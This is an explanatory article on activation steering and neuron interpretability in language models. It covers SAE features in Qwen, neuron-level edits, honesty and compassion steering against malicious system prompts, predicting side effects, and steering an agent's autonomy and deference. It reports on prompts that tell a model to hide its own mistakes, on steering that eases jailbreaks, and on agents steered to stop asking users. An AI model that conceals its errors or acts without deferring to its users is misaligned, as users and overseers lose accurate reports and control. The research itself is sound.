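
The team did measure the effect of language features over many responses. Across five models, the Chinese feature rose gradually over the tokens before an unwanted switch and peaked at the switch itself. The team then subtracted the feature's direction at the final layer, on the one token just before the first Chinese word:

x′ = x − λd

Larger values of λ reduced the share of responses that switched to Chinese, while subtracting the feature for an unrelated language made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the choice of direction matters. But the edit is much less disruptive than the one in the Kimi demonstration, because it changes only one token, at the final layer, where it can't affect later layers. It also requires knowing in advance where the switch will happen.

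The team also looked for the features responsible for endless repetition by comparing a repeated token's activations at its first and last occurrence, which controls for the token's identity. In Qwen3-8B, turning these features up made normal responses repetitive, and turning them down reduced repetition in responses prone to it.

The same features were also active when repetition was correct, such as when a user asked the model to repeat a question or the model copied out the options in a multiple-choice test. The team therefore decided against training the model to suppress them. Steering a repetition feature down to stop loops might similarly make a coding agent less reliable at copying file paths and function names, which tool calls often have to reproduce exactly. *Qwen-Scope* did not test tool calls.

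The team did not run benchmarks with steering on. It tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following on models it had trained further, with steering off. It says that steering a model while it runs may harm performance on unrelated tasks, and gives this as a reason for turning to training.

### Using features to train the model

The Qwen team first tried, without success, to steer the model towards better answers for use in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to a question, receives a score for each and learns to favour the better ones. The team found that steering alone couldn't produce correct answers on tasks needing precise reasoning over several steps. Steering could also make the text less fluent, so the model might have learned to write unnatural text.

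The team instead steered the model towards bad answers. For each question, the model wrote most of its answers normally and one with the repetition features turned up. Normal sampling rarely produces endless repetition, so the steered answer gave the model an example to learn from. Any loss of fluency didn't matter, because training taught the model to avoid that answer. Repetition fell much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested.

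The effect on other abilities was mixed. On MGSM, a multilingual set of maths problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose from 76.56% to 82.40%, compared with 77.64% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 71.04% to 68.96%, compared with 70.42% after ordinary training.

For stray Chinese, the team added a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. If f is the Chinese feature's activation before the SAE sets any values to zero, and m is its usual average in another language, then on text in that language the loss is:

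L = L_text + λ·ReLU(f − m)

The penalty is zero until the Chinese feature rises above its usual level. With the smaller of two training sets, it cut the share of responses with unwanted Chinese from 0.68% to 0.31% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.83% to 0.62% in Qwen3-8B. The team says the models kept their general ability, and most scores changed little. However, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 2.06 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 2.88 points lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but 2.40 points higher on HumanEval, a coding test.

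Suppressing a feature for a language the answer shouldn't contain can therefore still coincide with changes of two or three points on other tasks. These figures don't predict how much steering would hurt performance, because the training changes the parameters and lets the model adapt to the penalty.

### What it means to push one neuron

In Qwen3, as in most recent models, each MLP neuron multiplies two numbers. If x is the block's input for a token, neuron i computes:

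a_i = SiLU(g_i · x) × (u_i · x)

The vectors g_i and u_i are part of the model's parameters. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor is close to zero unless x points in the right direction. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can be too. The neuron then adds a_i·w_i to the residual stream, where w_i is another fixed vector. Setting the neuron to a chosen value c changes the stream by:

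h′ = h + (c − a_i)w_i

This is the clamping formula from earlier, with the neuron's output vector in place of the SAE's direction. It has no reconstruction error, and anyone with the model's parameters already has every w_i. In a mixture-of-experts model, each neuron belongs to one expert, so an edit that only scales the neuron's value has no effect on tokens that the router doesn't send to that expert.

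An edit to one neuron can be large. If w_i has norm 0.5 and the neuron's activation is 0, setting the activation to 16 adds a vector of norm 8, the same size as the slang edit in the first worked example.

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to have too many unrelated meanings, but some have since returned to neurons. In October 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions, which were about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of an SAE. That result concerns how few units are needed to trace a computation, and a unit that helps with tracing may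 still be hard to describe or unsafe to turn up.

### The claim that most neurons have one main job

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He had helped popularise the view that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons, but he now thinks the main evidence for it was misread.

Cammarata's central example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as an arbitrary mixture, but Cammarata says it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V-shape description is more convincing than a phrase chosen to cover two known cases because it also fits images for which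 the old description, "cats and cars", is wrong.

Cammarata describes a neuron by looking for what its examples have in common. When he is stuck, he asks how he would describe it without listing groups of nouns. One neuron in a language model responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. He also counts a neuron as having one job when its responses have grown from one pattern to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this growth recursive generalization.

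In Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is apparently one of a neuron's two signs, positive or negative. Zvi also quotes the essay's figures for the rest: about 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says he found similar results in larger models, including Kimi K3, but he has left the details to a companion paper, which had not yet appeared according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

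### Why the jump from 1.7% to 90% is misleading

The new figure is far higher than the 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL that Cammarata managed to interpret at OpenAI in 2023, but Zvi objects that this is not an "apples-to-apples" comparison. Qwen3-32B is a newer and much larger model. The new figure also counts poles instead of whole neurons, so a neuron with a different job at each pole would count as two successes. In 2023, OpenAI scored explanations by how well they predicted a neuron's activations, while the new audit checks whether a pole has one main job. A neuron can pass the audit with a description that would predict its activations poorly.

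The essay has a better comparison, which uses the same model as in 2023, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that when Cammarata went back to it with modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. But the change from 1.7% to 70% reflects both better tools and a different standard, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

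Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and that several of the neurons Cammarata describes as having one meaning still look like mixtures to him. The disagreement is partly about how to count a neuron's meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts that strongly activate a neuron into groups and writes a separate explanation for each group. A neuron that Cammarata would describe as having one job with two offshoots could have three meanings under NeuronScope.

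The choice matters little for interpreting the model, since a careful description of a neuron can list its secondary meanings. It matters more for steering, because the neuron adds the same vector w_i whichever meaning activated it. Turning the neuron up therefore strengthens all of that vector's effects.

Cammarata's evidence is also mainly about what activates a neuron, and the tests of labels in Gemma showed that this can be a poor guide to what an edit will do. Nanda raises a related worry about combinations of neurons. A neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different when another neuron is active, so a list of single meanings may never fully describe what the neurons do.

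A single neuron could also be too narrow for a style edit. One that Cammarata describes tracks the righteousness someone feels when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. He says that larger models have narrower neurons and that a broad idea such as deception is probably made of many smaller parts. If slang is similar, no single neuron in Kimi would do what feature 43205 does, and an experimenter would have to choose a group of neurons and a strength for each.

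### Pushing 442,368 neurons one at a time

The website Neuron Personas shows how a model answered "Who are you?" when every one of its MLP neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time. The model is probably Qwen3-8B, because the site covers 442,368 neurons, which matches that model's 36 layers of 12,288. Pushing each neuron in both directions produced 884,736 replies.

| Reply | Number | Share of all replies |
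|---|---|---|
| Claimed to be someone or something other than an AI | 34,220 | 3.9% |
| Off topic | 35,074 | 4.0% |
| Still an assistant, but changed and rated at least 6 for weirdness | 8,827 | 1.0% |

About one push in 26 therefore made the model give up its identity as an AI, and about one in 11 produced one of the three kinds of reply in the table. The site counts incoherent replies and milder changes to the assistant separately, so a higher share of pushes altered the answer in some way. Between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons (4% to 8% of the model's total) must have produced a new persona in at least one direction, depending on how many did so in both.

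These neurons are probably not all about identity. A model's answer to "Who are you?" depends on a short sequence of tokens, and changing one of them can change the rest. For example, once the model has written "I am a" instead of its own name, it has to finish the sentence with some description of itself.

Neuron Personas reports its main totals without stating the steering strength, which affects the rates. Weaker steering would leave more replies normal, and stronger steering would turn more of the personas into gibberish. The 3.9% figure is therefore a result for one way of steering neurons, not a general estimate of how often a small edit changes a model's identity. A fair baseline would steer the model by the same distance in random directions and count the personas again. If that rate were also about 4%, the replies would show more about how easily the model's answer changes than about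 the neurons.

The experiment is still a useful warning, because many edits that each changed only one neuron at one layer made the model misstate a fact about itself that it normally gets right. The question was very short, and an edit that left this answer intact could still affect a file path in a long agent run.

### A neuron that counted drinks

Goodfire has described an edit to one neuron that apparently had no such side effects. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, discussed a question from WeirdChat, a collection of prompts to which models consistently give strange answers. The user is at a party and has had four drinks while everyone else has had eight, and models consistently say yes when the user, as "basically the sober one", asks whether to drive home.

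A colleague of Balsam's traced the answer back through the model and found a neuron whose activation grew with the number of drinks, but not by enough. Increasing its activation made the model give the right answer, and Balsam said the change had no off-target effects.

He didn't name the model, the steering strength or the tests behind that claim. It could mean that benchmark scores or the other WeirdChat answers stayed the same, or only that nobody noticed a problem. The choice of test matters because the obvious risks involve questions similar to the original one.

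Suppose the neuron's value rises by 0.5 for each drink, and the model answers that the person shouldn't drive once it reaches 3. After four drinks the value is only 2, so the model wrongly answers that they can drive. Doubling the value to 4 corrects the answer, and so does adding 1 to make it 3. But adding 1 also raises the value from 0 to 1 for someone who has drunk nothing, as if they had had two drinks, and on every text unrelated to drinking. The two edits therefore produce the same answer to the party question but could have different effects on almost all other text.

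A convincing test would vary the number of drinks from zero upwards, include soft drinks and people who stopped drinking the day before, and ask unrelated questions that involve counting. Without such results, the drinks neuron shows that one neuron can control an answer, but the claim about side effects remains untested in public.

### Steering as proof and as repair

Balsam doesn't regard the drinks edit as a proper fix. On the podcast, he called steering "cheating as a solution". He thinks it is excellent causal evidence, because if changing a neuron changes the answer, the neuron matters. But it only shows what the model would have done with a different internal value, and he sees no clear way to turn that into a general repair. He compares a trained model to a badly organised old code base. Researchers are getting good at reading the code with interpretability tools, but rewriting it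 remains an unsolved problem. He wants a way to train a model so that the neuron responds by the right amount.

Alibaba's team reached a similar position through practice. It used steering to find what caused stray Chinese text and endless repetition, then corrected both through training. Style edits are somewhat different, because a user who wants slang for one conversation isn't trying to fix a fault in the model.

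Balsam also offers an explanation for why stronger edits damage a model. Some concepts lie along a curve in activation space. The days of the week, for example, form a circle, and a straight line from Monday to Friday cuts across it. The two days are three of seven steps apart going the shorter way around, an angle of about 154°, so the midpoint of the line is only cos(77°), or 22%, of the radius from the centre. No day is represented there, and the later layers receive an activation unlike those in training. Balsam says this is why users of Ember saw no effect at low strengths and gibberish at high ones.

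Balsam's alternative is to follow the curve. For emotions, Goodfire has the model write happy text, sad text and so on, averages the activations for each emotion, and fits a curve through the averages. Balsam says steering along this curve changes the tone consistently for almost any input without degrading the model, but he gave no scores on the podcast. The same procedure could be tried on slang, with texts ranging from formal to very slangy. If the averages lay close to a straight line, following them would be no different from adding αd. If they curved, the bend would show how far adding αd moves the activations away from those of text the model normally writes.

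## What changing tone or honesty costs in general ability

Balsam claimed that Goodfire can change a model's emotional tone without degrading the model, but he gave no scores. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested for such degradation in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They steered Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B towards compassion and honesty, then ran standard benchmarks with the steering still on.

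The steering was meant to defend against malicious system prompts. One kind of prompt told the model to be cold to a distressed user, and another told it to cover up its own mistakes. In both cases, the steering had to restore normal behaviour.

### A direction with a boundary

The team derived the directions from contrasting prompts, without an SAE. For honesty, they wrote 50 training scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each scenario under two system prompts that differed only in a closing instruction to tell the truth or to deflect. For compassion, the model gave compassionate and dismissive answers to 50 emotionally difficult messages.

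The team averaged each answer's activations at one layer into a single vector e, then trained a linear probe, in this case a logistic regression, to tell good answers from bad ones:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b)))

The steering direction v̂ is the classifier's weight vector w scaled to length 1. A token's projection, ρ = h·v̂, measures how far its activation h lies along that direction. The classifier's boundary m is the projection at which it assigns equal probability to good and bad.

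In three of the four combinations of model and trait, v̂ pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the two groups' averages, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.94. For honesty in Qwen, the similarity was 0.80. The classifier's main advantage is therefore its boundary, which determines whether the software steers at each token.

### Three rules for moving a token

Write μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the average projections of good and bad answers, and σ⁺ for the standard deviation among the good ones. The first rule is ordinary addition on every token, with the gap between the two averages as the unit of strength:

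h′ = h + α(μ⁺ − μ⁻)v̂

The second moves a token to a target projection s, but only if it is below the boundary:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, where s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

The third reflects a token across the boundary, again only if it is below:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

Suppose dishonest answers have an average projection of 2 and honest ones 6, with σ⁺ = 0.25 and the boundary at 4. For honesty in Llama, the team's best settings were α = 4 for the fixed and mirror rules and α = 36 for the target rule. With these settings, the fixed rule adds 4 × 4 = 16 to a token at 3, moving it to 19. The target rule adds 12, moving the token to 6 + 36 × 0.25 = 15. The mirror rule adds 2 × 4 × (4 − 3) = 8, moving it to 11. With α = 1, the mirror rule would have moved it to 5, its mirror image across the boundary.

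| Projection before | Fixed addition | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 19 | 15 | 11 |
| 3.9 | 19.9 | 15 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 21 | 5 | 5 |

Thirty-six standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds because σ⁺ describes averages over whole answers, which vary much less than single tokens. The rules differ most for a token just below the boundary. The target rule moves a token at 3.9 by 11.1, while the mirror rule moves it by 0.8.

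### Traits, coherence and benchmark scores

A language model scored new answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. The table gives the results for Llama with steering applied to every token, including those in the prompt. The MMLU columns show the change from an unsteered score of 82.2%.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
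| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | about −13 | 78 | 87 | about −7 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | −16.4 | 75 | 91 | −3.9 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | −3.3 | 71 | 95 | −0.1 |

All three rules restored much of the lost trait, but they reduced general ability by very different amounts. As with Goodfire's pirate edit, coherence was a poor measure of this loss. Under honesty steering, the fixed and mirror rules both scored 89 for coherence, but the fixed rule lost about four times as many MMLU points.

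The mirror rule kept more ability partly because it steered less. It closed 55% of the honesty gap between the malicious and good prompts, compared with 77% for the target rule. A fair comparison would set all three rules to the same honesty score. Weaker steering can't explain the compassion results on Qwen, where the mirror and target rules reached 78 and 77, compared with 71 for fixed addition. Those two rules stayed within about 2.5 MMLU points of the baseline, while fixed addition lowered the MMLU score.

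The other two benchmarks test written answers. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn conversations, which a language model scores from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered and unsteered models' answers to the same instruction, so a win rate below 50% means steering made the answers worse. On Llama, fixed addition scored below the baseline on both benchmarks at its chosen strengths and far lower at higher strengths. The mirror rule stayed close to the baseline. The target rule did well under compassion steering but scored lower under honesty steering, as on MMLU.

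Herbster and colleagues later added a third trait, toxicity, which they hadn't used to develop the rules. Steering Llama away from toxic language by fixed addition cut its AlpacaEval win rate to 37% at α = 1 and 6% at α = 3. The win rate stayed between 44% and 51% across the target rule's full range, and between 49% and 53% across the mirror rule's. A judge may dislike an answer's tone as well as its content, so a low win rate doesn't necessarily mean lost ability.

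At high strengths of compassion steering, fixed addition lowered Llama's MMLU score below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The model had probably stopped choosing between the options.

### Why honesty steering cost 16 points

Under the target rule, Llama's error rate on MMLU nearly doubled, from 17.8% to 34.2%. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to the rule's effect on neutral text. The classifier learned to separate honest from dishonest accounts of a mistake, and a chemistry question is neither. In Llama, tokens from such text often fell below or close to the honesty boundary, so the rule treated them as dishonest and moved them a long way.

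The explanation fits the other results. The mirror rule, which barely moves tokens just below the boundary, lost only 3.3 points. In Qwen, the target rule lost at most about 0.6 points under honesty steering, so the rule doesn't always cause this damage. A direct test would be to lower the boundary in Llama until ordinary text lies above it, then check whether the MMLU score recovers and the honesty score holds.

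In Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the rest of the crew, steering the two impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. The paper attributes the rise to honesty on the grounds that neither rule measurably reduces ability. But the target rule lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points with the same honesty direction, so some of the rise to 95% may come from the impostors playing badly. The 80% win rate with the mirror rule is therefore better evidence that honesty helped the crew win.

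Steering only the generated tokens was much less effective. Honesty scores fell to between 38 and 42, and compassion scores to 62. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. They ran the capability benchmarks only with every token steered, so the effect of steering only the generated tokens on general ability is unknown.

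### Repetition over many turns

Damage from steering can also build up over a conversation without showing in a single answer. The team had a steered copy of the model talk to an unsteered copy playing the user, either for five turns about a concealed mistake or for ten turns in which the user was distressed. They counted sentences that closely resembled earlier ones, as well as repeated four-token sequences (roughly four words each).

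Repetition grows in any long conversation, but on Llama fixed addition increased it most and the mirror rule least. When fixed addition was used to steer toward compassion, repeated sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn and coherence declined, while the rate under the mirror rule stayed steady. At α = 4 or more, fixed addition also lengthened compassionate answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

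A coding agent may take far more than ten turns, and its earlier output stays in its context. If a steered agent begins to repeat itself, it will read that repetition at every later step. The study didn't test agents or tool calls, but its results are a reason to measure repetition late in a run as well as at the start.

### What compassion can tell us about slang

Increasing compassion is closer to a style edit than increasing honesty, because it mostly changes how the model speaks to someone. The results show that researchers can change the tone of a 70-billion-parameter model and leave its MMLU score almost unchanged, but this depends on the steering rule. Fixed addition, the usual form of steering, lowered the score by about seven points.

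These results are less reassuring about slang, because compassion steering returned the model to its normal manner. Answers to ordinary questions are presumably already on the compassionate side of the boundary, so the target and mirror rules change little in them. A slang boundary would separate slang from standard English, and nearly everything a coding agent writes, including its tool calls, would be on the standard side, so both rules would edit almost every token. The honesty result on Llama, where ordinary text also fell on the wrong side, may therefore be a better guide to the risk of steering toward slang.

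*The Assistant Axis* (2026) has the same limitation. It tested a gentler rule on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, using a direction that runs from other characters to the model's usual assistant persona. With τ as the threshold, the rule is:

h′ = h − min(ρ − τ, 0)v̂

A token below τ moves exactly to τ, and all other tokens stay where they are. In the earlier example, with τ = 4, the token at 3 would move to 4, whereas Herbster's rules would move it to 11, 15 or 19. To get a useful effect, the researchers had to apply this adjustment at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a bad persona, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

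The researchers set τ close to the average projection of ordinary assistant answers, so the rule kept the model near its usual persona. They also steered models away from that persona, which is more like adding slang than the rule is. When told to act as a debugger, the steered Qwen model claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. The paper reports benchmark scores only for the rule, so they don't show how much general ability a model loses when it takes on a new persona.

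### How an average hides a lost skill

*The Assistant Axis* chose its layers and threshold by summing the percentage losses on its four benchmarks. A 6% gain in maths would therefore cancel a 6% loss in following instructions, although an agent may depend much more on following instructions. The paper also reports the chosen setting's scores on those same benchmarks, whereas *How Far Can You Steer* uses a fresh test.

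An average can also hide a large loss within one benchmark. MMLU covers 57 subjects. If an edit lowered scores by 30 points in three of them and left the rest unchanged, the average would fall by only 1.6 points, assuming subjects of equal size, and many people would dismiss that as noise. MMLU also contains no tool calls, so a model could lose the ability to write them and keep its score.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by less than 5%. The same steering made it easier to jailbreak the models, or get past their safety training. The researchers treat the stable scores as evidence that the rise in jailbreaks didn't come from a general loss of ability. The results also show that scores on these two benchmarks can stay stable while other behaviour changes.

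Tests that need only a short answer can miss errors that build up over a long answer. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) calls MMLU "dose-blind" when the model answers in a single pass, and relies instead on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems for which the model writes out its working. A small chance of error at each step adds up over a solution, as it does over the tool calls in a long agent run.

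Herbster and colleagues, by contrast, found that MMLU was the most sensitive of their three benchmarks. The two teams may have run MMLU differently or steered at different strengths, so a stable MMLU score doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in every paper.

Which tokens the edit covers also affects the score. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared its method with existing ones on MMLU. When the edit covered only the last token of the prompt, the methods scored about the same. When it covered every token, the older methods collapsed at their best settings and produced fragments of web addresses.

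Small tests can miss small losses in ability. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) checks ability on 11 MMLU topics and 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a reasoning test. At 80% accuracy, a score from 500 questions has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

### Finding a strength that leaves ability intact

In October 2024, Anthropic measured how far it could steer 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet before the model's general ability suffered. It tested steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. Unexpectedly, this range was about the same for all 29 features. If the factors use the same scale as Templeton and colleagues' clamps, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which they clamped to ten times its maximum activation, was well outside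 this range.

Steering at a strength that preserved MMLU scores could still change other behaviour. As the factor for a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" increased from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Anthropic also sampled only ten answers per question, so it could have missed small losses within the safe range.

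In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues compared steering vectors with three other ways of reducing social bias, including prompting and fine-tuning. The steering vectors affected MMLU scores the least.

A steering strength that is safe for one model may be too weak or too strong for another, because activations differ in size between models. *Persona Matters* (2026) sets the strength α to 2 for all its models to make them comparable, but does not rescale the vectors.

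Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, scale the strength by z̄, the average of a model's nonzero SAE activations on ordinary text:

α_new = α_ref × z̄_new / z̄_ref

Their reference is GPT-2, where a strength of 5 works well. If z̄ were 2 in GPT-2 and 12 in another model, the formula would give a strength of 30. In their tests, the formula achieved at least 93% of the best improvement in topic match that a full search found.

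The formula is designed to find the strength that best produces the topic, but that strength may reduce general ability. One of the paper's examples of successful legal steering is a string of phrases such as "Court proceedings Court of Appeal". The largest model in the paper also had only 2.6 billion parameters. The formula could give a starting point for Kimi, but the experimenter would still need to test lower strengths on real tasks.

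Bas found that how cleanly a direction separates the training examples doesn't predict whether steering with it will succeed, although larger training sets allowed stronger steering.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing thousands of features at several strengths takes a lot of compute, so two 2026 papers try to predict the side effects instead. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) studied 300 SAE features in each of four models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and recorded the changes in the model's token scores (Δℓ) and in the SAE features at a later layer.

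The first prediction target is stability, or whether the feature pushes the output in a consistent direction:

S = average of |cos(Δℓ_i, Δℓ̄)|

Here Δℓ_i is the change on passage i and Δℓ̄ is the average change. The second target is collateral spread, the number of later features that move by more than 0.05. Duan also divides this number by the size of the change in token scores, to avoid favouring features that do very little.

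The predictors, which can be computed without steering, include how closely a feature's direction resembles other features' directions, which features activate alongside it, and how strongly it promotes particular tokens. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement for the number of later features that moved was 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B. The correlation for a version of stability that also counts the sign of the effect was 0.45 in Llama and 0.40 in Gemma.

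On new text, the Llama features predicted to be clean moved 26% fewer other features, relative to their effect, than those predicted to be messy, but they were no more stable. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean did better on both measures. The best predictor also differed between models. To use the method on Kimi, researchers would first have to steer a few hundred of its features and refit the predictions. They would also need to check that moving fewer other features protects tool calls, because Duan edited one token at a time and ran no task benchmarks.

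Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, predict changes in behaviour instead. They steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and had another language model rate the answers for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Even at strengths below the level at which the text broke down, steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

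Their forecast uses only unsteered text. Probes learn to recognise each behaviour from activations at a later layer, and a separate map estimates how a change at the steering layer affects that later layer. Together, the probes and the map correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases flagged as major side effects. That is accurate enough to help choose which behaviours to test first.

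Measuring the similarity between two steering directions predicts side effects much less well. Each pair has only one similarity score, but the side effects often depend on which of the two directions is used to steer. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough.

A single scale from elaborate to terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Initiative and depth of explanation rose and fell together along this scale, so turning up the concision feature that Bissell mentioned in Kimi could make a coding agent show less initiative as well as write shorter messages.

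## Steering an agent's habits in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B

Yap's March 2026 preprint counts an agent's tool calls to measure how steering changes its behavior. Yap tried to steer five traits in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (how bold or cautious the model is) and deference to the user. The study shows how far an edit to the residual stream can change tool use when that is the aim. It doesn't test whether a style edit damages tool use, because none of the five traits is a matter of style.

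### A model with two kinds of memory

Qwen's model card for the base version of this model lists 40 layers, in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one ordinary attention layer. Only the attention layers store separate results for every earlier token. Every layer also has 256 experts. The router picks eight for each token, and all tokens also pass through one shared expert. About 3 billion parameters are active for any token, and the residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide.

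A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a matrix S of fixed size, however long the text is, and updates it at each token t:

S_t = g_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The layer computes a key k_t and a value v_t from the token. The first term scales the old matrix down by a factor g_t and erases part of what was stored under that key, and the second term writes the new value there. β_t sets how much the layer overwrites. The layer reads the memory by multiplying S_t by a query vector. An edit to a prompt token changes the keys and values that later layers write, so the edit can affect the answer through this matrix as well as through the stored results in the attention layers.

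Yap trained nine SAEs at different points in the residual stream, each with 16,384 features, eight times the width of the stream. Training took about 72 GPU-hours, and the whole project cost roughly $250 in rented computing.

### From a probe to a steering vector

For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on contrasting examples. The probe's input was the list of SAE feature activations z rather than the raw activation, and its output was a score:

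score = w_probe · z + c

A positive weight w_j means that feature j tends to accompany more of the trait. The most direct way to raise the score is to move z along the weights, to z + αw_probe. Because the decoder is linear, its output then changes by an amount that doesn't depend on z:

[W_decᵀ(z + αw_probe) + b] − [W_decᵀz + b] = αW_decᵀw_probe

The steering vector is therefore v = W_decᵀw_probe, the sum of the feature directions d_j, each multiplied by its probe weight. The edit is ordinary addition, h′ = h + αv. This method uses the SAE only once, to build v, and adds no reconstruction error.

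The alternative would be to change the feature scores inside the SAE before TopK chooses which ones to keep. Suppose the weakest feature that TopK keeps scores 3, and the experimenter wants to raise a feature that scores 1. Raising it by 1.9 would do nothing, because 2.9 is still below 3. Raising it by 2.1 would switch it on at 3.1 and switch off the feature that scored 3. Adding v avoids these jumps, so the experimenter can adjust the strength smoothly.

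The disadvantage is that v also subtracts the direction of every feature with a negative weight, even on tokens where that feature is inactive. The SAE's decoder could never do this, because feature activations can't be negative. These vectors also combine many features, whereas the slang edit in Kimi used one. Half of the squared norm comes from 48 features in the autonomy vector and 113 in the tool-use vector.

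### Asking the user or acting

The agent worked through 50 scenarios under each of 36 conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. The conditions differed in the vector, its strength and which tokens Yap steered. The agent had tools for asking the user a question, searching the web, running code, reading a file and writing a file. Tool replies came from a cache, so changes in live search results could not affect the comparison.

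Yap counted the agent's requests to the user and its calls to the other four tools. He reported the size of each change as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. The counts don't show whether the agent completed its task. An agent that runs code instead of asking a necessary question would score as more autonomous even if it got the answer wrong.

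Without steering, the model asked the user for help an average of 1.04 times per scenario and made 0.30 other calls, all of them web searches. With the autonomy vector at α = 2 on every token, requests for help fell to 0.12 and other calls rose to 2.10. Nearly half of the steered model's calls ran code, which the unsteered model never did. The effect on other calls was d = 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.43, so it is clearly real but its size is uncertain. Yap's figure of 78% for how often the unsteered model asks for help is a share of its 67 tool calls, not of scenarios.

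The table gives averages per scenario with steering on every token.

| Vector | α | Requests to the user | Other tool calls | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy | 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy | 5 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tool use | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use | 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
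| Tool use | 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |
| Deference | 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 58% |
| Deference | 2 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 46% |
| Deference | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

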